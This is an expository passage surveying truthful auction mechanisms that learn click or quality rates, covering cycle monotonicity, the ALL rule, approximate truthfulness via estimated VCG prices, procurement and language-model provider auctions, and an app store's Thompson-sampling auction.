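Suppose that whenever an advertiser could have certain values, it could also have those values multiplied by any fraction. If an advertiser with no value for any click is to pay nothing, the average payment for a cycle-monotone rule must be

$$P(b) = b \cdot C(b) - \int_0^1 b \cdot C(tb)\,dt.$$

The integral runs over bids in which the advertiser scales all its values down by the same factor $t$. With one ad, substituting $u = tb$ gives Myerson's formula. The payment does not include comparisons between the advertiser's ads, since cycle monotonicity already accounts for them.

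This makes the random-rebate method easy to extend. As Babaioff and colleagues describe it, the auctioneer follows the 2010 procedure, but when it lowers an advertiser's bids, it multiplies all of them by the same random number. It bases the payment or rebate on the total reported value of the clicks on all the advertiser's ads.

If an advertiser can only scale all its bids together, the scale is its single private number. The 2010 proof therefore shows that the average payment matches the formula for the altered rule. It does not show that an advertiser can't gain by changing the ratio between two bids. Rochet's theorem rules this out if the altered rule is also cycle-monotone. When the random multiplier is $\chi$, the altered rule gives the same result on $x_0, \dots, x_k$ as the original rule gives on $\chi x_0, \dots, \chi x_k$. The original rule satisfies the cycle-monotonicity inequality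 for the scaled list, and dividing by $\chi$ gives the inequality for the unscaled one. Averaging over $\chi$ preserves it.

The guarantees from the single-value case still hold. The method also covers the MIDR rules of the previous section, all of which are cycle-monotone. Outside advertising, researchers used it to speed up payments for batch jobs in a cloud system and to compute payments in a procurement auction that protects bidders' privacy.

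The auctioneer can therefore charge truthful payments for any cycle-monotone rule despite the missing clicks. But Babaioff and colleagues warned that cycle monotonicity is very restrictive, and the rest of their 2013 paper deals with how few useful rules satisfy it.

### Ex-post truthful rules must ignore the bids

Suppose a single advertiser has several ads and the auctioneer never skips a round. If honest bidding must be optimal for every click realisation, the choice of ad cannot depend on the bids.

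Suppose the bids did matter, so that for some click table, two lists of bids $x$ and $y$ give the ads different chances of running in some round. Take the earliest round $t$ in which this happens for any table and any bids. Let $z$ be a list in which every ad's bid is higher than in both $x$ and $y$. In round $t$, $z$ must give different chances from at least one of $x$ and $y$, say $x$. The chances add up to 1 under both lists, so some ad $i$ has a smaller chance of running under $z$ than under $x$.

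Now change the table from round $t$ onwards, so that the user in round $t$ would click only on ad $i$ and no later user would click on anything. The auctioneer chooses the ad for round $t$ before it sees any of these clicks, so all its choices up to then stay the same. Before round $t$ the bids make no difference, and after it there are no clicks. Hence only the chance of a click on ad $i$ in round $t$ differs between $x$ and $z$, and the left side of the weak monotonicity condition is

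$$(z_i - x_i)\times\big(\text{chance of ad } i \text{ under } z - \text{chance of ad } i \text{ under } x\big) < 0.$$

Weak monotonicity fails, so no truthful payments exist.

Suppose that in round 1 the auctioneer shows ad 1 for bids of (2, 1) and ad 2 for bids of (3, 4). If the table's only click is on ad 1 in round 1, a truthful advertiser that values the click at 2 gets it and one that values it at 3 does not. The extra charge for the click would have to be at most 2 for the first advertiser to bid truthfully and at least 3 for the second, so no charge works for both.

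The contradiction arises even if the auctioneer sees the whole click table after the last round or knows the CTRs from the start, so the proof does not depend on the auctioneer lacking the data needed to compute payments. In the 2009 theorem, the missing clicks were the whole difficulty. Here ex-post truthfulness itself is too demanding, because it must hold on tables where the next click falls on an ad that looked worse.

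With several advertisers, a round that goes to a rival looks like a skipped round to everyone else. An advertiser can then affect the outcome by bidding enough to win rounds, but it still cannot usefully steer the choice among its own ads:

- For a deterministic rule, there is some level $B$ such that the advertiser's bids stop mattering once all of them exceed $B$.
- For a randomised rule, the guaranteed share of the best possible welfare is no better than that of a rule that picks one of the advertiser's ads at random and shows it throughout. With a lone advertiser that has $m$ ads, this is $1/m$.

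The randomised case uses the fact that changing the bids barely changes the allocation when all the bids are high enough and not too far apart. Suppose every user would click on any ad, and the advertiser bids the same large amount for all $m$ ads. Some ad then gets at most $T/m$ rounds on average. If the advertiser multiplies its bid for that ad by a large constant, the ad is worth far more than the others but still gets only about $T/m$ rounds.

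### Why a menu of prices does not help

Auctioneers often handle complicated preferences by offering a menu of options at prices the bidder cannot influence. The bidder picks the option it likes best, so it gains nothing by lying. In 2013 Babaioff and colleagues thought that price-based mechanisms did not seem feasible for learning auctions either.

The menu is hard to design because the shoe shop does not know its ads' CTRs. If the shop can buy 1,000 showings of either ad, it has to work out what a showing of each is worth. With a click worth 1.00 for boots and 0.60 for sandals, boots are the better choice at equal prices only if their CTR is more than 60% of the sandals' CTR. Charging per click removes the risk of paying for showings that get no clicks, but the shop still needs the CTRs to compare the two ads.

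The shop does know what a click is worth, so the auctioneer could offer 30 clicks on boots for one price and 30 on sandals for another. But it cannot guarantee those clicks, which would take about 1,000 rounds at a CTR of 3% and about 30,000 at 0.1%, perhaps more than the whole auction has. If the auctioneer picks the option itself using test results, it is again using the rule that ranked boots and sandals wrongly.

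### The rule ALL

Two simple approaches satisfy stochastic truthfulness, which is a weaker requirement than ex-post truthfulness. The auctioneer can ignore the bids and show a random ad in every round, or it can draw one ad at random from each advertiser's set and run a truthful single-value auction among the drawn ads. With a single advertiser who has $m$ ads, both approaches achieve only the average value of those ads, which can be as little as $1/m$ of the value of the best one.

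Babaioff and colleagues found a rule that does somewhat better and called it ALL. It requires values per click of at most 1.

1. For $T_0$ rounds, the auctioneer shows an ad chosen uniformly at random from all $m$ ads and counts the clicks $n_j$ on each.
2. In every later round, it shows ad $j$ with probability $b_j n_j/T_0$.
3. With the remaining probability, it shows an ad chosen uniformly at random.

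The probabilities in step 2 add up to at most 1, because no bid exceeds 1 and there are at most $T_0$ clicks. A single exploration round gives the same average result in the later rounds as a thousand, but with very high variance.

Suppose two advertisers have one ad each. Ad 1 has a value of 1 per click and a CTR of 80%, so it is worth 0.8 per impression, and ad 2 is worth nothing. The auctioneer tests ad 1 in half the test rounds, so $n_1/T_0$ averages $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. In each later round, it shows ad 1 with probability 0.4 based on the clicks and otherwise picks an ad at random. Ad 1 therefore runs in $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 70\%$ of the later rounds, and ALL yields $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ per round. A random choice yields 0.40, and always showing the best ad yields 0.80. Advertiser 1 pays 0.08 per round on average.

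In general, write $w_j = v_j\mu_j$ for the value of ad $j$ per impression and $\bar w$ for the average over all ads. With honest bids, ALL earns on average, in each later round,

$$\bar w + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j}(w_j - \bar w)^2,$$

which is the result of a random choice plus the variance of the ads' values. ALL beats a random choice whenever the ads differ in value. Since no $w_j$ exceeds 1, however, it always earns less than twice as much as a random choice, and with low CTRs it earns hardly any more. In the example with bids of 1.00 and 1.50 and CTRs of 10% and 5%, after scaling the highest bid to 1, ALL gains about 0.1% over choosing at random.

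The single-value auction from 2010 is far better than ALL if every advertiser has one ad, but ALL can do better when one advertiser owns most of the ads. Suppose one advertiser has nine of ten ads, one of those nine is worth 0.8 per impression, and all the other ads, including the rival's, are worth nothing. Drawing one ad per advertiser earns at most $0.8/9 = 0.089$ per round and ALL earns 0.138 in its later rounds, while always showing the best ad would earn 0.8.

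### Why ALL is cycle-monotone

In a later round, the average number of clicks on ad $i$ is

$$C_i(b) = \frac{\mu_i}{m}\Big(1 + b_i\mu_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} b_j\mu_j\Big).$$

Raising the bid for ad $j$ by one unit costs ad $i$ an average of $\mu_i\mu_j/m^2$ clicks, and raising the bid for ad $i$ costs ad $j$ exactly as many. Because of this symmetry, there is a single quadratic function $U(b)$ whose slope in each bid is the number of clicks on that ad. $U$ is also convex. If an advertiser changes its bids by amounts $d_i$, the curvature of $U$ in that direction is

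$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i (\mu_i d_i)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i \mu_i d_i\Big)^2\Big),$$

which cannot be negative, because the sums run over at most $m$ ads.

A convex function lies above its tangents, so for any two lists of bids

$$(x_j - x_{j-1})\cdot C(x_j) \geq U(x_j) - U(x_{j-1}).$$

Summing this inequality around a cycle makes the right side zero, which gives the cycle monotonicity condition. The exploration rounds satisfy this condition because their allocations do not depend on the bids. The auctioneer does not know $U$, which contains the CTRs, but does not need to, because it runs ALL only once and uses random scaling to compute the payments.

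Babaioff and colleagues' own proof works in the opposite direction, solving for the bids in terms of the clicks. It constructs a penalty function such that the clicks delivered by ALL maximise reported value minus the penalty. They found that the required curvature did not hold for several otherwise promising rules that would have earned more.

For a lone advertiser, they add a dummy rival with a bid of zero, because their proof needs at least two advertisers. If the lone advertiser's ads are worth 0.8 and 0, the dummy lowers ALL's result to 0.41, barely above a random choice. The convexity argument above works without a rival, so the dummy appears unnecessary.

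The test-first rule fails because it lacks symmetry. Where it switches from boots to sandals, the clicks that boots lose and sandals gain are proportional to the true CTRs, but the switching point depends on the test results.

### The open problem

Babaioff and colleagues described designing a stochastically truthful mechanism that achieves the optimal approximation for advertisers with several ads as a major open problem. If the auctioneer knew the CTRs, VCG would solve this problem with no loss. In the 2015 version of their work, they still suggested studying several ads per advertiser, along with ad slots that differ in the value of a click.

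No solution seems to have been published by 2026, and later research has mostly dealt with related problems. In *Simple Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Rich Advertising Auctions* (2022), each advertiser submits one bid and a set of ads that the auctioneer may choose from, and can lie about either. Myerson's payments are still truthful if the advertiser's clicks never fall when it raises its bid or adds an ad to the set, but the rule with the highest welfare violates this condition. In *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, each participant has a single private cost.

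Stochastic truthfulness can be out of reach even with one value per advertiser. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Truthful Bandit Mechanisms for Repeated Two-stage Ad Auctions*, studied platforms that have too many ads to run an accurate CTR model on all of them. A cheaper first stage picks a few ads, and the accurate model then supplies CTRs for a second-price auction among those. In their example, the first stage picks two of three ads:

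| | Predicted CTR in the second stage |
|---|---|
| Ad 1 | 0.8 or 0.001, equally likely |
| Ad 2 | 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0 |
| Ad 3 | always 0.32 |

If all three advertisers bid 1, the best pair is ads 1 and 2, and ad 1 wins 70% of the time. If advertiser 1 raises its bid to 1.50, the best pair becomes ads 1 and 3. Ad 1 then loses whenever its CTR is low, and wins only 50% of the time. Because the best rule is not monotone, Li and colleagues were able to prove that every stochastically truthful mechanism has regret proportional to $T$ in some cases. They then aimed for a fixed share of the best welfare instead, which a test-first mechanism can approach with a further loss of order $T^{2/3}$.

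That argument does not apply when advertisers have several ads and there is a single stage, because the best rule for known CTRs is then truthful with VCG payments. The only difficulty is that the auctioneer has to learn the CTRs.

A technique from *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) looks more relevant. It uses random samples to choose among options whose average values are unknown, without the sampling errors that normally spoil exact truthfulness. It can pick an option with probability exactly proportional to an exponential function of its average value. For ads, this would mean showing ad $j$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda b_j\mu_j}$ for some constant $\lambda$. This rule has the same symmetry and convexity as ALL, and it loses at most $(\ln m)/\lambda$ per round compared with the best ad. With $\lambda = 10$ and ads worth 0.8 and 0,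 it would show the better ad more than 99.9% of the time.

The number of samples this takes is random and has no upper limit, but an auction has a fixed number of rounds. By the polynomial argument of the previous section, an auction of $T$ rounds can only produce probabilities that are polynomials in the CTRs, and exponential weights are not polynomials. A polynomial rule that approximates them might work instead, and neither of the 2013 impossibility results rules one out.

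## 2020 to 2026: VCG prices from estimated values and approximate truthfulness

Most of the prior-free auctions so far keep honest bidding exactly optimal, but require free test rounds or random rebates. Since 2020, researchers have more often accepted a small departure from exact truthfulness. The seller estimates what each outcome is worth and charges VCG prices computed from the estimates. Bidders may gain by lying, but the researchers prove an upper bound on the total gain. If the bound grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, the average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

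### Bidders who do not know their own values

In the pay-per-click model, only the CTRs are unknown, and the auctioneer can observe clicks. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (Kandasamy, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) studies bidders who do not know their own values. Its main example is a company that runs its customers' applications on one computing cluster and assigns each customer a service level. A customer learns what a service level earns it only by using it, and the earnings vary with traffic and machine failures. The seller does not see these earnings, so it has to ask customers to report them.

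In each round, the seller picks a service level for each of the $n$ customers and charges each a price. Customer $i$ then earns a random amount, which averages $v_i(s)$ for service level $s$, and reports a figure to the seller. Unlike an advertiser that bids once, a customer can lie in every round and may accept early losses to gain later. Nazerzadeh and colleagues considered similar reports in 2008, but did not work out how fast the losses grow.

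### Three regrets

Kandasamy and colleagues compare the results with what VCG would achieve if everyone knew all the values. The welfare regret $R^w$ is the total value lost, the agents' regret $R^a$ is the profit that the customers lose between them, and the seller's regret $R_0$ is the profit that the seller loses. Payments cancel, so $R^w = R^a + R_0$. A seller can make its own regret negative by overcharging, but this raises the agents' regret by the same amount. The paper therefore bounds the largest of the three:

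$$\max\left(nR^w,\; R^a,\; R_0\right).$$

The factor $n$ arises because each customer's VCG profit is the total welfare minus an amount that customer cannot influence, so a loss of welfare can reduce every customer's profit by the same amount.

For any algorithm and any $T \geq 128n$, there are values for which this maximum averages at least

$$\tfrac{1}{50}(n-1)^{4/3}\,T^{2/3},$$

even if every customer is honest. The 2009 bounds came from the demand for truthfulness, but this one comes from the difficulty of estimating VCG prices.

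Suppose two customers compete for one item over a million rounds. The item is worth 0.90 per round to customer 1 and about 0.50 to customer 2, whose reports have a standard deviation of 0.5. Customer 1 should always win and pay customer 2's value. Each round that gives the item to customer 2 as a test loses about 0.40 of welfare.

| Tests of customer 2 | Welfare lost | Typical error in the price | Error over a million rounds |
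|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.05 | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 0.0016 | 1,600 |

Customer 1 overpays if the price is too high, and the seller loses revenue if it is too low. The best compromise is on the order of $T^{2/3}$ tests.

The random-rebate auction of 2010 has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, but only for welfare. In the example with bids of 1.00 and 1.50, if $\delta = 1/T$, advertiser 1 almost always pays its full bid of 1.00 per click instead of the VCG price of 0.75. Over a million rounds, it earns 25,000 less than under VCG. Rare rebates offset this loss on average, but Kandasamy and colleagues take the largest regret in each run before averaging, so the loss still counts.

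### Cycles of testing and selling

Their algorithm, VCG-Learn, alternates between testing and selling. Let $K$ be the smallest number of rounds in which every customer can try every service level. Cycle $q$ starts with $K$ free test rounds, followed by $\lfloor \frac{5}{6}K\sqrt{q} \rfloor$ rounds in which the seller picks the outcome with the highest estimated welfare and charges estimated VCG prices. With two customers and one item, $K = 2$, and the selling phase lasts one round in the first cycle, 16 in the hundredth and 158 in the 9,000th. Over a million rounds, about 18,500 are free.

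The seller has to decide who bears the uncertainty about prices. If it estimates the rival's value at 0.50 with a margin of error of 0.05, it can charge the winner 0.55 or 0.45. It also has to decide whether to learn only from the test rounds or from all rounds, and this choice determines how truthful the mechanism is:

- **Test rounds only, customer knows its values.** Such a customer can submit its values once before round 1, and honesty is then exactly optimal, whatever the others do.
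- **Test rounds only, customer reports its earnings.** Lying gains at most order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ on average, ignoring logarithms, whatever the others do.
- **All rounds, customer reports its earnings.** The ceiling is $n$ times higher. It also requires the other customers to report consistently, for example by always reporting half of what they earned.

When the seller uses only test rounds, a customer's reports influence what it gets, but not the price of any given outcome, so lying helps only if it corrects an error in the seller's estimate of that customer's own value. Suppose an item is worth 0.50 to a customer and costs 0.48, but the customer's tests averaged 0.45. If the customer reports honestly, the seller gives the item to someone else, and the customer misses a profit of 0.02 per round. Exaggerated reports would have won the item, but the customer would have had to know that its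 tests were unlucky.

The ceiling on gains is high in short campaigns. For two customers, one item and earnings between 0 and 1, it is an average of 0.24 per round over a million rounds and 0.03 over a billion. The true gains are probably much smaller. In a simulation with ten bidders and 3,000 rounds, learning from all rounds gave lower regret than learning only from test rounds.

### Asking for preferences

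Some people would struggle to report any figure. A grid operator may pay households to shift their heating or cooling, but few households could put a price on the discomfort. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, have the operator ask each household which of two options it prefers. They assume that a household prefers option $a$ to option $a'$ with probability

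$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(a)-u(a'))}},$$

where $u$ is the household's utility. This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. If one option is better by 1, the household picks it 73% of the time, so the frequency of its answers reveals how much better it is.

The operator asks each household to compare the most informative pairs of options, estimates the household's costs from its answers, and computes VCG allocations and payments from the estimates. The operator can learn only differences in cost from these answers, so the guarantee that honest households lose little also requires an option known to cost nothing.

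If each household answers $m$ questions and costs depend on $d$ features of an option, then with high probability a household can gain at most order $d/\sqrt{m}$ by lying. If the operator alternates between questions and allocations over $T$ rounds, the total gain is at most order $dT^{2/3}$, which matches the rate for numerical reports.

Landolt and colleagues simulated an electricity market in which households' cost parameters lay between 0.1 and 0.5. One household answered 1,000 questions as if its parameters were higher or lower than they were. The table gives the household's largest gain over answering honestly, across several runs.

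| Change in stated costs | Operator pays the stated cost | VCG payments |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.04 |
| −0.1 | −0.14 | 0.01 |
| +0.1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| +0.2 | 0.22 | 0.01 |

VCG payments removed most of the reward for exaggerating. The theorem covers all lies, not only the four tried in the simulation, but it relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

### Buying from producers with private costs

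In a procurement auction, the platform buys and the bidders sell. In *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, Yiling Chen, Shi Feng and Sadie Zhao consider $n$ producers, each of which knows its own cost per round. The platform does not know how much value each producer delivers, which may vary across $G$ *contexts*, such as different weather conditions in an electricity market. Costs and values lie between 0 and 1, and each producer submits one asking price before round 1.

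If the platform knew the value each producer delivers, it would score each producer by that value minus the asking price and buy from the one with the highest score, or from nobody if all scores were negative. Suppose producer 1 delivers 0.70 and asks 0.30, and producer 2 delivers 0.60 and asks 0.35. Their scores are 0.40 and 0.25, so producer 1 wins. The VCG payment is $0.70 - 0.25 = 0.45$, the highest price producer 1 could have asked and still won.

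*Explore-then-commit* is the procurement version of testing first and selling afterwards. The platform pays 1 in each of $M$ test rounds and then freezes its estimates, both for choosing winners and for setting payments. Honesty is exactly optimal, as in the 2009 mechanism, and honest producers never lose money. The regret is at most of order

$$M + T\sqrt{\frac{nG}{M}},$$

ignoring logarithms. With the best choice of $M$, it is of order $(nG)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

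### Frozen-payment UCB

To reduce the regret, Chen and colleagues freeze only the estimates used for payments. The platform tests the producers for about $\sqrt{nGT}$ rounds and computes all later payments from those tests. It chooses winners with a UCB rule, whose estimates it keeps updating. If producers are honest, the regret is of order $\sqrt{nGT}$, as for an ordinary bandit algorithm.

Participants can now gain by lying, because the platform sets prices with one set of estimates and chooses winners with another. Suppose the only producer delivers a value of 0.50.

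- If the frozen estimate is 0.52 and the producer's cost is 0.51, an honest producer stops winning once the platform has learned the true value. If it asks 0.49 instead, it keeps winning, receives 0.52 each time and makes a profit of 0.01 per round.
- If the frozen estimate is 0.48 and the cost is 0.49, an honest producer wins but receives only 0.48, and loses 0.01 per round. It would do better to ask more than 0.50 and lose the auction.

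Errors of this size are normal, because the standard error is 0.016 after 1,000 tests of something that succeeds half the time. The second case also shows that this mechanism, unlike explore-then-commit, can make an honest producer lose money.

The ceiling on the gain from lying depends on a *margin condition*. If the producer in question is honest, the best choice in every context must beat the next best, including buying from nobody, by at least $\rho$. The gain is then at most of order

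$$\frac{nG}{\rho^2} + T\sqrt{\frac{nG}{M}},$$

ignoring logarithms. The first term limits the number of rounds in which the UCB rule still picks the wrong producer. The second is the error in the frozen payments, added up over all rounds. With about $\sqrt{T}$ tests and a fixed number of producers and contexts, the second term is of order $T^{3/4}$, an average gain of order $T^{-1/4}$ per round. Ignoring constants, that is 0.03 over a million rounds and 0.006 over a billion.

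This rate requires $\rho$ to be at least of order $\sqrt{nG\log(2TnG)}\;T^{-3/8}$. With three producers, three contexts and a million rounds, this expression is about 0.07, not counting a constant that Chen and colleagues leave unspecified. If costs and values vary smoothly at random, close contests are rare, and the probability that the condition fails shrinks in proportion to $\rho$.

They also prove a lower bound. For any mechanism that computes its payments from $M$ tests unaffected by the asking prices, there are constants $c$ and $C$ such that

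$$\text{gain from lying} + C \times \text{regret} \;\geq\; c\left(M + \frac{T-M}{\sqrt{M}}\right)$$

in the worst case. The gain here is what a producer could get if it chose its asking price after seeing the test results, and the ceiling above also holds for this more demanding measure. The $M$ tests themselves lose welfare. They leave a payment error of order $1/\sqrt{M}$, and for producers whose cost is close to their value, this error leads either to a gain from lying or to a wrong choice.

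Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ allows only about $\sqrt{T}$ tests, so the gain from lying must be at least of order $T^{3/4}$. The right-hand side is smallest, at order $T^{2/3}$, when $M$ is of order $T^{2/3}$. Explore-then-commit achieves this with no gain from lying. Frozen payments therefore make sense only for a platform that cares more about welfare than incentives. The bound does not cover mechanisms that keep updating their payments with later data.

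### A simulation with strategic producers

Chen and colleagues simulated three producers and three contexts. For the frozen-payment mechanism, they also searched a grid of asking prices for profitable deviations, giving the search access to the random outcomes of each run. The table shows the welfare regret.

| Rounds | Frozen payments, honest | Frozen payments, searched bids | Explore-then-commit, honest |
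|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 370 | 805 | 712 |
| 100,000 | 412 | 651 | 1,123 |
| 200,000 | 451 | 455 | 1,786 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 531 | 5,235 |

Lying more than doubled the regret at 50,000 rounds, though the standard error of that figure is 324. From 200,000 rounds on, lying had almost no effect. But the best producer leads by 0.25 to 0.43 in every context, so this easy case has none of the close contests that the lower bound relies on.

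### Choosing language-model providers

Platforms that route users' questions to competing language models face a similar problem. Each provider knows what it costs to answer a question, but the platform has to learn how good the answers are. Patra, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Reverse Auctions for Adaptive Selection via Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, adapt the random-rebate method to this case. They claim exact truthfulness with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, where regret measures the user's loss rather than the loss in total welfare. With probability $\delta$, the platform raises a provider's asking price $b$ at random, up to a maximum $\bar c$. If that provider still wins, it receives an extra $(\bar c - b)/\delta$ per question.

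Their learning rule scores the providers for each question and drops those that score more than a set tolerance below the best. It then tests the remaining providers in turn. Chen and colleagues point out two gaps in the proof that a provider never gets fewer questions when it lowers its asking price.

Asking prices affect what the platform learns, because the platform tests only providers it has not dropped, and which ones it drops depends on the asking prices. The proof assumes that asking prices have no such effect, on the grounds that the rotation is fixed.

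The proof also assumes that if one provider lowers its price, the platform never drops a provider that it would otherwise have kept. Suppose two providers have scores of 0.50 and 0.40 and the tolerance is 0.15, so both remain. If the first lowers its price by 0.10, its score rises to 0.60 and the platform drops the second. The second provider then gets fewer tests, so its margin of error stays wide, which can raise its score for later questions.

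Chen and colleagues conclude that the current proof does not establish exact truthfulness, although the mechanism may still be approximately truthful. As of early December 2026, Patra and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

The random step causes a separate problem. It also changes the allocation rule, and the 2010 method corrects for this with the exponent $1/(1-\delta)$. Patra and colleagues omit the correction and draw the raised price uniformly between $b$ and $\bar c$, so a provider can gain by misreporting its cost. Suppose there is one provider with a cost of 0.40, the platform buys whenever the price passed to the rule is at most 0.50, $\bar c = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The provider makes an average profit of 0.10 if it asks 0.40 and 0.12 if it asks 0. The gain is proportional to $\delta$, and a raised price of $\bar c - (\bar c - b)\gamma^{1/(1-\delta)}$, with $\gamma$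 uniform between 0 and 1, would remove it.

### Providers who must learn their own costs

Providers may not know what a particular kind of question costs them until they have answered some. Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference*, let each provider submit a new bid for every question. The platform pays a fixed high price for test questions. For other questions, it considers only the providers whose answers seem good enough and chooses the one with the lowest bid, adjusted for how often it has tried each provider. The winner's payment depends on its rivals' bids, not its own.

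A provider's bid still affects later rounds by changing who gains experience. Rontogiannis and colleagues show that if a provider does not know how many questions will follow, bidding its current cost estimate is nevertheless its best strategy in the worst case, since the current question may be the last. If providers know the number of questions, this strategy is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which a provider that deviates alone gains an amount per question that tends to zero. The average price approaches the second-lowest cost among the qualified providers, with an error of order $T^{-1/3}$ at the best setting.

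The experiments ran the platform on recorded answers from small open models, with costs derived from list prices. On graduate-level science questions, where two qualified models had similar costs, the final average price outside the tests was 12% below the cheapest list price. On school mathematics, where the cheapest qualified model had a large cost advantage, the price was 37% above the cheapest list price.

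### Small lies or large rebates

Kandasamy and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect bidders to be honest when lying gains them almost nothing, especially if they do not know their own values. Bidders also need information to profit from lying. In the frozen-payment example, the producer has to know that the frozen estimate is too high, but it submits its asking price before the tests.

Babaioff and colleagues objected in 2008 that a bidder with a small reason to lie may lie by a lot. The frozen-payment example supports this, because the producer with a cost of 0.51 earns the same 0.01 per round whether it asks 0.49 or 0. Suppose there is a second context, where this producer delivers 0.60 and a rival delivers 0.90 at a cost of 0.10. The rival wins there whatever the first producer asks. It receives $0.90 - 0.09 = 0.81$ if the first producer is honest, 0.79 if the first producer asks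 0.49, and only 0.30 if it asks 0, so a lie that gains the first producer 0.01 in one context can cost its rival 0.51 in another.

Having many bidders does not solve this problem. In many markets, a bidder among thousands has little reason to lie because it has little influence on prices. Here the reason to lie comes from estimation errors, which grow with the number of bidders if the number of tests stays the same. Bidding software could also make small gains worth pursuing, because a program can easily try many strategies over many campaigns. The theorem for VCG-Learn covers such strategies within a campaign, but its ceiling on the gain from lying is low only when the campaign is very long.

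Random rebates can be enormous, and they remove the gain from lying only for bidders who care solely about their average profit. Approximate truthfulness seems the lesser problem when bidders are cautious and campaigns are long.

Other recent mechanisms avoid this choice by changing the problem:

- Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, study a buyer who pays people to label images and has to learn how reliable they are. Honest reporting is optimal with high probability, and the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible. But they assume that the labellers care only about the current round, which excludes the lies that pay off later.
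- Hu and Duan (2025), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Linear Bandit Games with Private Contexts*, consider participants whose private information is their context. They stay as close as truthfulness allows to Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, and achieve regret of order $\ln T$.
- Abhishek, Jain and Gujar (2020), in *Designing Truthful Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits based Sponsored Search Auctions*, keep truthfulness in ad auctions where CTRs depend on $d$ features of the context. Their worst-case regret is of order $n^2\sqrt{dT\log T}$, which is $n$ times the rate without strategic bidders.

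Explore-then-commit needs neither rebates nor an assumption that bidders ignore small gains. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, the highest possible surplus over a million rounds is about 709,000. Explore-then-commit loses 0.74% of it, and the frozen-payment mechanism loses 0.07%. Under explore-then-commit, the platform also pays the maximum price in about 20,800 test rounds, compared with 1,000 under the frozen-payment mechanism.

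## Predicted click rates in working ad auctions, and measurements of 2020 to 2026

Ad platforms run auctions without knowing the true CTRs. A prediction model trained on past showings estimates each ad's CTR as $q_i$, and the auction ranks ads and sets prices as if $q_i$ were the true CTR. With one ad space, the winner pays the same estimated VCG price as in the running-estimates example. Honest bidding is therefore optimal within a single round, but a bid can still change later predictions, which is why underbidding was profitable in that example.

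### Who charges VCG prices

VCG differs from the usual search auction when there are several ad slots. Varian and Harris (2013), both at Google, reported in *VCG in Theory and Practice* that Google and Microsoft sold search ads by *generalized second price* (GSP) auction, while Facebook used VCG. Under GSP, each advertiser pays the lowest bid that would have kept its slot.

Suppose two slots have CTRs of 10% and 8% for any ad, and three advertisers value a click at 1.00, 0.80 and 0.40. If all bid their true values under GSP, advertiser 1 pays 0.80 per click in the top slot and earns $0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.020$ per impression. If it bid 0.70 instead, it would get the second slot, pay 0.40 per click and earn 0.048 per impression. Under VCG, it would pay 0.48 per click in the top slot and earn 0.052 per impression, so bidding its true value is better.

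Meta, which owns Facebook, still describes bids in language that suits a truthful auction, though this does not establish that it still charges VCG prices. Its *Cost Per Action Ads*, updated in June 2026, defines the bid as the value the advertiser places on the action it wants, such as a link click. According to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*, the auction combines the bid, the predicted chance that the user will engage, and a measure of ad quality into one score.

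Auctions for banner ads on other websites have moved from second-price to first-price. PPC Land attributes the change to publishers running a parallel auction in the user's browser, and AdExchanger's *Google Switches AdSense to a First Price Auction* covers Google's move. The winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so computing the payment doesn't require a rival's CTR. This removes the payment half of the obstacle, but it also removes the incentive to bid truthfully.

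### What practice changes in the model

The bandit model assumes a few ads, with many rounds for each. Real keywords often get too little traffic for that. In the app store described below, the median keyword had 37 bidders, about 1,400 showings and nine installs in a week. Advertisers can also change their bids at any time, whereas the standard model assumes they bid once.

In the basic bandit model, clicks on one ad provide no evidence about another. A prediction model that uses features of the ad and the user can estimate a new shoe ad's CTR from clicks on older shoe ads. This weakens the obstacle to using VCG, but the prediction's accuracy depends on how closely the new ad resembles the older ones.

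Differences among users also complicate payments as well as learning. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (2023) studies auctions that test first and then choose among policies that match ads to users. Truthful payments exist if the auctioneer always follows the policy with the highest reported welfare, but they are harder to compute. Suppose a low bid would have shown an ad to young users, and a higher bid shows it to older ones. The truthful payment depends on clicks from young users, which the auctioneer has to estimate because those users never saw the ad in the selling phase. Unlike in the single-ad-space auction, the advertiser's own CTR does not cancel out of the price.

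### An app store that tests new ads

*Auctions Meet Bandits* (Rashid, Rafieian and Ghili, 2026) measures the effects of exploration in a real market. The data come from an Android app store with over 40 million monthly active users in a large Asian country. Each search shows one sponsored app, and its developer pays only if the user installs it, so the unknown quantity is the install rate rather than the CTR. Unusually, the data include the losing bids.

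The store learns by *Thompson sampling*. For each ad and keyword, it keeps a Beta distribution over the install rate, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. In every auction it draws a random score from each ad's distribution, shows the ad with the highest product of bid and score, and sets the second price from the same scores. If the user installs the app, the store adds 1 to the winner's $\alpha$; otherwise it adds 1 to the winner's $\beta$. The losers' distributions do not change.

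Every new ad starts at $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 9$, which gives it a mean score of 10%. The median new ad's true install rate was 0.13%. After 90 showings without an install, a new ad would still have a mean score of 1%.

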